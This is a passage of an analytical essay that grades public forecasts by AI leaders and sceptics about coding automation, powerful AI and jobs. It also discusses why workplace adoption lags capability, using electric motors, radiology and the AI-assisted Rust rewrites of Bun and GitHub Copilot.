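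If Amodei meant only Anthropic, his forecast was closer to correct. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but changed this to "on many teams" when Benioff asked about all the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that the company's average was more like 50% of the code merged into the shared codebase. Including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%.

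Later figures come from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's account in May, and the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Montoro (2026) describes what the filing includes about code.

| Date | What it counts | AI's share at Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
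| Before February 2025 | Merged code | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Merged code | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Programming for Anthropic's products | 90% | Axios |
| May 2026 | Lines merged into production | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | "Contributions" to the company's code | Over 90% | Anthropic's filing |

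The May figure is lower than January's because it covers less code. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It calls the 80% conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and the other 20% includes code that other software generated automatically. So Amodei's October 2025 claim may have been roughly true of all code, but Redwood Research was right that it wasn't true of the code people usually have in mind.

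Anthropic therefore reached 90% between seven and eighteen months after the forecast, depending on what counts. Redwood Research had guessed nine to fifteen months. Amodei's forecast was probably two or three times too fast for his own company, and further off for the industry.

Redwood Research also estimated how much this miss should count against him. If "three to six months" meant a median of four and a half, Amodei was giving the event about a 65% chance of happening within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. The article's author thinks a forecast of their own would have beaten his by a little over one bit, which is a modest margin. One bit means giving the actual result twice the probability, so the author would have put the chance of a miss at just over 70%. Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei had called the forecast true without clearly correcting himself.

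#### What the 90% leaves out

The filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, a change or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't give the share of code that goes into use without human editing. According to Montoro, Anthropic warns that outsiders haven't verified several of its operating figures, which come from internal systems.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much of people's earlier programming AI has replaced. If engineers write as much as before and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of their work. According to the filing, average daily code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level, so engineers who still typed as much as they did in 2024 would account for only about 2% of the total. Engineers do increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but AI's share of the code isn't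 enough to show that.

The figure of 45 is hard to reconcile with the multiple of eight that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter. If both measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. More likely, they count different kinds of code, or the May figure of eight describes a typical engineer while a few people running many agents raise the filing's average.

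Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least 4x. Anthropic's research staff later reported about 4x, though Anthropic thinks that figure was somewhat too high. The models had improved a lot by then, so the later figure doesn't show who was right about 2025.

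The forecast was about right on capability at the deadline, since AI could already write most of a program under a programmer's direction, but adoption was slower than predicted. The forecast did not cover jobs, although critics often judge it as if it did. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people considered it false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

### Amodei on powerful AI

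Amodei's best-known forecast, from his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", is that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he soon told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date, not necessarily the most likely. He could imagine obstacles that delayed it for 100 years, but "would certainly bet in favor of this decade". In March 2025 he was 70% to 80% confident that it would arrive in two, three or maybe four years, or between 2027 and 2029.

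In January 2026 Amodei again wrote, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. His earliest date was now about a year later than in his first essay, published fifteen months before. The range he gave in March 2025 is still possible. Anthropic's official position was firmer than his. Redwood Research describes the company as expecting powerful AI by early 2027.

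Unlike most terms of this kind, his has a long definition, so one can compare it with events:

| Powerful AI should | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels | Met in mathematics, not shown in most other fields |
| Do everything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable people | Not met. The best model won 20% of runs at the hardest level of a strategy game, against about 85% for top players |
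| Work alone for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would | Partly met. The best models complete week-long software tasks about half the time, but none fully met Epoch AI's staff standard on any task |
| Run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed | Agents already work much faster than people, but not yet at the required skill |

Powerful AI has not arrived in 2026, and almost certainly won't in the few weeks that remain. Amodei named 2026 only as the earliest possibility, so this counts only slightly against him. Anthropic's prediction of early 2027 is a harder test, because within a few months models would have to become as good at law, writing and running projects as they are at mathematics.

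Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research in August under human supervision. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), which reprints an agency story, reports that Claude does that share by itself. Such headlines make Amodei's forecasts seem closer to coming true than they are.

### Amodei on entry-level office jobs

Amodei said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. The forecast remains open until May 2030. Even then, it may be impossible to call it simply wrong, because he said "could" and gave no probability.

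Nothing on that scale has happened so far. US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, and AI may have caused only part of that. At that rate, employment in this group would take about 21 years to fall by half. Amodei's prediction can come true by 2030 only if the decline becomes much faster, which could happen if agents that became good only in 2026 spread quickly through offices.

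In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's forecast, because McCrory was describing the past and Amodei the years up to 2030. But Amodei had urged people to prepare for an effect that might begin within a year, and fourteen months later his own company had found no clear sign of it.

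By September, Anthropic was presenting scenarios instead of one warning. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers three levels of disruption to the US job market. In the headline case, one in five white-collar jobs could disappear over four years. That would be a greater loss than half of entry-level white-collar jobs, unless entry-level jobs make up 40% or more of all white-collar work.

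This forecast has also changed in the retelling. A machine-written news summary, 金融界's *AI业内人士交锋技术性失业，阿莫迪称50%白领岗位1-5年或被取代* (2026), presents it in the headline as the possible loss of half of all white-collar jobs. The summary covers a July 2026 argument that began when an old interview with Amodei spread on X. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called Amodei's forecast alarmist. He argued that earlier technologies had eliminated occupations without causing lasting mass unemployment, and that people should listen to economists on this question instead of AI insiders.

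### Musk, Altman, Schmidt and Suleyman

Four other leaders made forecasts with dates close to 2026: Elon Musk, who runs xAI; Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI.

| Forecast | Due | Capability | Adoption | Labour effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong | Not forecast | Not forecast |
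| Altman, January 2025: the first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Right for some software work | Right in software, barely begun elsewhere | Not forecast |
| Schmidt, April 2025: AI will replace the vast majority of programmers | April 2026 | Partly right | Too fast | Wrong |
| Schmidt, April 2025: AI will match the best graduate students in mathematics | April 2026 | About right | Not forecast | Not forecast |
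| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out novel insights will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Right | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Musk, January 2026: AI might be smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open, unlikely this year | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI will fully automate most tasks that people do at a computer | February to August 2027 | Open | Open, looks too fast | Not forecast |

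Musk's first forecast was wrong on any reasonable definition of "smarter". In late 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and many ordinary people would have done better on at least some of them. His next forecast can't be judged without a definition, because AI now solves mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, yet makes errors of judgment that a competent employee would notice.

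Altman's forecast about agents is the hardest to grade. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks public predictions, marks it as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That seems harsh, since Altman qualified the forecast with "may" and "first". Programmers were handing real tasks to coding agents by the end of 2025, and Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of billions of dollars a year soon afterwards. But Altman also wrote that agents might materially change companies' output, and there is little evidence that they did in 2025. METR's late-2025 trial found no statistically clear gain even for software developers.

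Altman's forecast that systems capable of novel insights would arrive has come true. In 2026 AI agents found a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and AI solved hundreds of other open problems. These problems are all in mathematics, and models reused existing ideas when Epoch AI asked them to design research, but new insights in a single field are enough to meet his forecast.

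Schmidt made both of his April forecasts in the same talk. His mathematics forecast was close, and by July he was predicting the kind of breakthrough that followed in 2026, a prediction Todd counts as one of the few good ones on the subject. His forecast about programmers failed, because companies still employed most of their programmers a year later. Schmidt had good reason to expect AI to get better at both mathematics and programming. But AI could fulfill the mathematics forecast by proving theorems, whereas replacing programmers also requires deciding which programs to write.

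Suleyman's forecast, which covers lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, has two to eight months left to run. If it means only that AI will be able to do most of their tasks when someone specifies them precisely, it could be nearly right, since models had matched experts on the original GDPval tasks by the month he made it. Full automation requires much more. In June the best model on AA-Briefcase's simulated office projects met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. AI was involved in under 6% of working time at the end of 2025, so most office tasks would have to go from no AI to full automation in little over a year.

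### Sceptics and bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, was badly wrong to dismiss Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics. He did much better on work. At the start of 2025 he correctly predicted that the year would not bring artificial general intelligence, that agents would be far from reliable, and that AI would replace fewer than 10% of workers, although most forecasters would have agreed with the last prediction.

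In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-3.5 could answer that kind of question by the end of that year. LeCun can still argue that answering in words isn't the same as understanding physical objects, but he chose the example himself. His forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away remains open. The evidence on jobs up to 2026 fits his view better than Amodei's, but he didn't say by when mass unemployment should have appeared if he were wrong.

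The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known sceptic, has published dated predictions since January 2018 and graded them every year. Many say that something will happen "not earlier than" a given date. For instance, he expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any American home, and no generally available robot hands with real dexterity before 2030. Such forecasts fail only if something happens early, so a forecaster who chooses late enough dates will rarely be wrong. Brooks also expected a widely recognised "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models arrived in that period, but it's debatable whether they count, since they are a form of deep learning.

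Bets are better than interviews because both sides have to agree on what would settle them. In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky expected faster progress and won. According to the AI Forecast Ledger, a Google system scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, enough for gold.

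Yudkowsky put the chance of this event at more than 16% and Christiano put it at less than 8%, so the site isn't quite right to list it as a forecast by Yudkowsky that came true. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71, and at 8%, Christiano's would be 0.85. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% would score 0.25. Yudkowsky was less wrong about this event than Christiano, but both probably underestimated AI progress.

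A broader bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, is still open. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some are now within reach or nearly so, such as turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are much harder to judge, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

### Lists of failed forecasts

Of the 12 forecasts on the AI Forecast Ledger in August 2026, five had settled and only one of those had come true. The four misses were forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. This 20% success rate doesn't come from a fair sample. By its own description, the site records the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to repeat a forecast because it is extreme. Correct but modest forecasts, such as a chief executive's prediction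 that next year's model would be somewhat better, are unlikely to be listed.

Timing also makes the optimists look worse, because the first forecasts to be resolved are mostly bold ones with short deadlines. A forecast that something will happen within a year can fail within a year, but if LeCun is right that there will be no human-level AI for a decade, the site can't record his success until the 2030s.

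The State of AI Report grades every prediction it has made since 2018. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. But of its latest ten, for the year to 2026, only two were full hits, the same 20% as in the AI Forecast Ledger. Giving half credit for the five that were partly right raises the score to 45%.

The State of AI Report calls a forecast partly right if it gets the trend right but the size wrong, or if events approach a threshold without crossing it. By that rule, Amodei's 90% forecast and Altman's forecast about agents would arguably both earn half credit. The five settled forecasts on the AI Forecast Ledger would then score 40%, close to the State of AI Report's 45%. Five forecasts are too few for the difference to mean anything, since one hit in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

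The State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, as it points out, and chooses what to predict. Most of its forecasts are for specific, fairly unlikely events, so getting 48% fully right is a respectable record. In an analysis of the 59 forecasts made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on what the AI industry would do and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Technical experts seem to lose much of their advantage when the outcome depends on governments and dealmakers.

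Many of the failed forecasts got the direction of change right but the date wrong. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. Amodei's forecast about code was also too early. The State of AI Report counts such cases as misses because a forecast has to be testable on its timing.

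### Commercial motive and inside knowledge

Company leaders profit if investors and customers believe that AI is improving fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei's claim that Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code therefore also gives investors a reason to buy its shares.

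The motive is real, but it doesn't explain everything leaders say, because some whose companies sell AI have given later dates. Lockwood has collected forecasts in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, and the chief executive of Baidu thought it was more than ten years away. But both companies also earn a lot from other products and had less need than OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money on the promise of a breakthrough, so their leaders' later dates weaken the suspicion without ruling it out.

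It is also unclear whether predicting mass unemployment helps an AI company. Such a prediction makes the product sound powerful but may turn voters and governments against the industry.

Leaders also see unreleased models, and in January 2026 Amodei cited how the next few months of models were shaping up as a reason to expect fast progress. This access should help them predict what AI will be able to do in the next year. It should help much less in predicting whether law firms will stop hiring graduates, because that depends on clients, courts and managers, about whom an AI company has no special knowledge. The record mostly fits this pattern. Todd suggests allowing six to 18 months for what leaders expect in six, and Anthropic reached 90% within that range. Schmidt's forecast about programmers' jobs has not yet come true, even with a similar allowance.

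Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising language models, and LeCun left Meta to start a company based on a different approach to AI. Redwood Research criticised Amodei's code claim, but the article's author put the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, and so had no obvious reason to play down AI progress.

Where a leader makes a claim can matter more than the motive. Redwood Research says it believes Anthropic's precise statements in system cards but puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks. A share prospectus should be even more reliable, because investors can sue if it misleads them. That protection is weaker when the key term is undefined. If "contribution" can mean a line, a change or a set of changes, it would be very hard to prove in court that Claude's share was below 90%.

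## Why work changes at a different speed from capability

AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but most firms still used them lightly and overall employment barely changed. One explanation is that AI isn't yet good enough at ordinary jobs. If so, its use could spread quickly once it is. Another is that firms have to change how they work before AI helps them much, which could take decades however good the models get.

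### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In 1990 the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s, according to Understanding AI. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft that drove every machine. An owner who simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from putting a small motor at each workstation, which saved energy, made the factory safer and let the owner rearrange it. Architects and engineers had to work out the details for each industry.

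David argued that the way a firm collects and passes on information is like the layout of a factory, so firms would have to change how they handled information before computers made them more productive. The United States had a productivity boom from 1997 to 2004, around the time many companies finished fitting computers into their work, but it's hard to say how much of the boom came from computers.

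A well-known July 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought little or no return. According to Understanding AI, that figure was for custom-built tools, and 40% of pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use. The researchers blamed the failures on poor fit with how people already worked. This supports David's explanation, but users also called the custom tools brittle and overengineered, so some probably failed because they were bad.

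Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Say a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is a valuable asset, but statisticians don't count it as output. When the ten return to their old work, the firm makes 108 units a day and takes two and a half years to make up the lost output. In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if it had included hidden investment of this kind connected with computers, software and research.

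The J-curve probably doesn't explain much about AI yet. It applies only when firms spend heavily on reorganisation, and a firm that uses AI lightly has little to reorganise. The theory is also easy to misuse, because anyone can describe a disappointing productivity figure as the bottom of the curve. Evidence that firms were putting many more hours into retraining and redesign would make that claim much stronger.

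### Weak steps, checking and liability

A firm may have good reason to turn down AI even if it is free. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, a mistake in any step can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a product takes ten steps, workers get each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the product worthless. About 60% of the products will be good (0.95¹⁰). If a free AI takes over one step but gets it right only 80% of the time, the share of good products falls to about 50%. The firm saves a tenth of its labour but loses about a sixth of its good output. Once the AI matches the workers' 95%, the firm should adopt it immediately, so a small improvement in a model can cause a large jump in its use.

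In the model, the remaining human work also becomes more valuable. Raising workers' success rate on one of the ten steps from 95% to 99% increases the share of good products by 2.5 percentage points when the other nine steps are 95% reliable, and by 3.7 points when AI does those nine steps with 99% reliability.

A firm can have a person check the weak step for mistakes, but it then has to pay for the checking and decide who is responsible for mistakes that get through. For example, a professional might charge $200 a case and make a serious error in 2% of cases, with insurance covering the damage. An AI might make serious errors in only 1% of cases, but if no insurer will cover them and each one costs the firm $50,000, the expected loss is $500 a case. The firm would keep the professional even though the AI is more accurate and otherwise free. Better models would help by making errors rarer,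 and an insurer willing to cover the errors would help too.

Licensing and procurement add further delays. A law may require a licensed person to sign the work, and a hospital or ministry may take a year to approve new software. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so by the time the review ended, the approved model would be far behind the newest one. If every version needs separate approval, the organisation will always be using an outdated model.

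### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used ideas like these to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method from turning it into something useful and getting people to use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes four steps:

- invention, such as a new way of training models
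- innovation, in which companies build products around the invention
- adoption, in which people and firms decide to use the products
- diffusion, in which organisations, laws and norms change to suit them

Each step has a different maximum speed. Researchers can improve a model in months, but an insurance company can't retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures that fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also points to a big gap between models and products and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Later steps also inform earlier ones, since developers often learn what a model gets wrong only when people use it for real work.

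Prospect gives two of their reasons for expecting change to take decades. One is that self-driving cars took much longer than forecast because so many unusual situations come up on the road. The other is that AI tools for predicting medical conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed in real hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested one such tool at a university hospital in Michigan. It missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

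The sepsis example is partly evidence against the argument, because a bad tool can spread quickly if it comes with software that people already have. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the sepsis tool before the independent test came out. Caution about safety didn't slow them down much, perhaps because the tool came from the company that supplied their patient-records software.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens from 2026, says the essay also cited a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The reply disputes how Narayanan and Kapoor use these numbers, which date from August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. A single early figure can't establish how fast use is growing. By the end of 2025, AI was involved in 5.7% of working time on a forecasting panel's measure. If the two measures are comparable,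 the share rose by at least 63% in 16 months. At that rate, it would reach half of all working time around the end of 2031. Growth usually slows once the keenest users have signed up, but this is still fairly fast for a process expected to take decades.

### The case for fast adoption

People who expect fast adoption often accept the history of the electric motor but doubt that it applies to advanced AI. A motor had to fit into a building designed around a shaft. An AI that worked like a remote employee would read the same emails, join the same calls and use the same accounts as the person it replaced. Firms hire remote workers all the time without first redesigning how they work. If a redesign were needed, a good enough AI could help with it.

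AI also spreads through equipment that people already own. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while anyone with a web browser could start using ChatGPT the day it came out. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from established firms that are slow to adopt it. David's history offers some support for this, since the industries that were expanding and building new plants electrified first. But factories as a whole took about forty years to electrify, so competition from new plants didn't force the old ones to change quickly.

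AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, starting with slow diffusion. That claim is about advanced AI "once it exists", but nearly all the evidence of slow adoption concerns AI that could not replace a remote employee. In November 2026 the best models still failed to meet Epoch AI's full staff standard on any task. Both sides should expect slow adoption of such models, which is the main difficulty in using the record so far to settle the argument.

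Their predictions for 2025 and 2026 differed less than the argument suggests. *AI 2027* made a fairly mild forecast for jobs in late 2026, though many people associate it with sudden mass unemployment. It predicted that the market for junior software engineers would be "in turmoil" and that people who could manage teams of AIs would do very well. Employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, especially in programming, though it's unclear how much of this is due to AI.

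AI company leaders called 2025 the "year of agents". In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "decade of agents" would be more accurate, because so much work on agents remained. He was right about most offices, but programming changed much faster than that, especially inside AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implied that the economy would look much the same in 2026, and it mostly does. Their broad account fits what happened in software less well. They could reply that programmers are early adopters and that most organisations have yet to change. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why programming changed first, which an employer needs to know to judge when AI will change accounting.

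### Radiology after Hinton's forecast

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, a deadline that has just passed.

AI for radiology at first seemed to be advancing faster than forecast. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published CheXNet, a model trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Most detect a few specific problems in one kind of image.

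These tools don't always work as well outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that in three of five comparisons, pneumonia models did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Reading whatever scan comes in is also much harder than looking for one disease. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, a September 2025 test with 50 difficult cases, GPT-5 got 30% right and qualified radiologists got 83%. Newer models have probably improved a lot since then, but in 2025 Hinton's forecast was still wrong about capability for much of the job, so slow adoption by hospitals was not the only reason it failed.

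Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

This is partly because radiologists do much more than read images. They also talk to other doctors, supervise scans, carry out procedures and teach. In a 2013 study of Vancouver hospitals, they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading images by 44%, and radiologists found at least as many cancers as without it. If AI saved that much on every kind of image, a radiologist in Vancouver would save 16% of the working day. A 19% rise in demand would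 cancel this out, which would take nine years at 2% growth a year.

Most of the Swedish saving came from letting one radiologist read the low-risk scans that two would normally have read. A hospital that already uses one radiologist per scan can't save time that way unless it lets AI read some scans alone. US law makes this difficult for breast screening because it requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram.

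Having a doctor check the AI's diagnoses may also make them less accurate. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 180 radiologists and an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, because many gave the predictions too little weight. It also made them slower. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals would usually do better to give each case to either a person or the AI, not both. But someone would then have to accept responsibility for diagnoses that no doctor had seen.

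Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His 2016 remark combined a forecast about image analysis with advice to stop training radiologists. Becoming a radiologist in the US takes at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would now be missing five years' worth of new radiologists, or roughly 5,000 people, during a shortage. Even someone who fully agreed with Hinton's forecast should have wanted to keep training radiologists until hospitals began to need fewer of them.

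### The rewrites of Bun and Copilot

In software, two projects in 2026 went about as fast as anyone had forecast. One was a rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and many of its bugs were memory-handling mistakes that the language Rust prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes moving the whole program to Rust in 11 days, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

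Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. These reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Early on, the copies kept disrupting each other's work in the shared code until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When an error kept coming back, Sumner changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

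At first none of the new code worked. Claude got it to compile and then to pass Bun's existing tests. Those tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version just as well as the Zig one. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after it passed every test on all platforms.

The second project was at GitHub, where Stephen Toub led a rewrite of the software that runs the Copilot coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old software in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about three weeks of Toub's own time.

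| | Bun | Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days until the merge, then 14 weeks until a stable release | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" with migrating the Copilot runtime to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and connected the new software to other programs. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

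Bun's 11 days need a similar qualification. At that speed, the rewrite was 33 times as fast as Sumner's estimate of a year. But Bun (2026) released the first stable version in Rust on 20 August, 109 days after the work began, which is only 3.3 times as fast. Neither figure is quite fair. A rewrite by hand would also have needed some time between merging and release, and the August version included many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues.

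The wait worried some users. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) noted in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and warned that Anthropic gains commercially if people believe its AI can do this kind of work. Claude was producing changes faster than the project could deal with them. Bun's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting for a decision, nearly twice as many as 18 days earlier. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several missed release dates and counts over 5,000 open proposals in total.

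Still, the new version worked. Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, found signs of it in his own copy. Sumner reported 19 known regressions (things the rewrite broke), and the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For instance, one safety check in the Zig code also performed a necessary step. Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the step disappeared too.

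#### Why these projects could go so fast

Rewriting an existing program avoids most of the obstacles that slow AI down elsewhere. The old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to work out what a client wants. Engineers can do most of the checking by running existing tests. On Linux, Bun's suite has more than 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks, and running it costs far less than having engineers inspect every line. The work also divides easily into files that many agents can translate at once.

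Few people had to agree, either. Sumner could merge the code without asking a regulator, and most users could install the new version without having to learn anything. If a bug got through, the team could fix it in the next release, whereas a hospital can't correct a missed tumour with a later software update.

The teams had also done the slow reorganisation years earlier, by setting up automated tests and careful records of every change. Programmers developed these practices to catch each other's mistakes long before AI could write code, and they are the software equivalent of rewiring the factory. The rewrites are therefore weaker evidence that AI can spread quickly without reorganisation. A law firm that wanted the same speed would first need an equivalent of Bun's test suite, and it isn't clear what that would be for a negotiation.

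Writing new software is harder for agents, even at the same companies. Engineer's Codex notes that nobody can fully specify in advance how a complex new system should work or how its screens should feel, so people work this out by trial and error. Even in a rewrite, agents are most likely to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

Neither project obviously replaced anyone. Sumner thinks the realistic alternative was to keep fixing Bun's bugs indefinitely, because the team couldn't stop other work for a year. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, also describes a project that was impractical before agents. Downie (2026), who once spent a long time moving a much smaller program by hand, draws the same lesson from Toub's project in *Making the migration affordable*. AI can therefore do years' worth of engineering work without eliminating any engineers'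 jobs, at least while companies have a long list of projects that used to be impractical.

### Could forecasters have predicted the delay?

Slow adoption counts against a forecast about jobs but not against one about capability, which doesn't depend on what people will do. Someone who predicts that employers will need half as many programmers by a certain date is also predicting how employers, customers and courts will behave. David's paper was 26 years old when Hinton spoke about radiologists, so forecasters could already have known that new technology can take decades to change work.

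A forecaster can date a labour effect by estimating when AI will be able to do the work at an acceptable cost, then separately estimating and adding the time it takes to check, approve and reorganise. This delay varies so much that adding a standard one to every forecast would not help much. AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in under two years, while electric motors took about forty years to spread.

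The features of a job help predict how long the delay will be. It should be short where a computer can check the result, mistakes are easy to reverse and the person using AI can decide alone. It should be long where a licensed person has to sign off and an error can kill someone. A forecaster using only these features in 2023 would have expected programming to change years before radiology. Many of the boldest forecasts instead gave a single date for all office work.

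People who expect change to take decades should also say what result would count against their forecast. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan and Kapoor named after their essay, argues that the social effects of a technology are hard to predict from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened. This unpredictability is a good reason to give wide ranges of dates, but it doesn't favour late dates over early ones.

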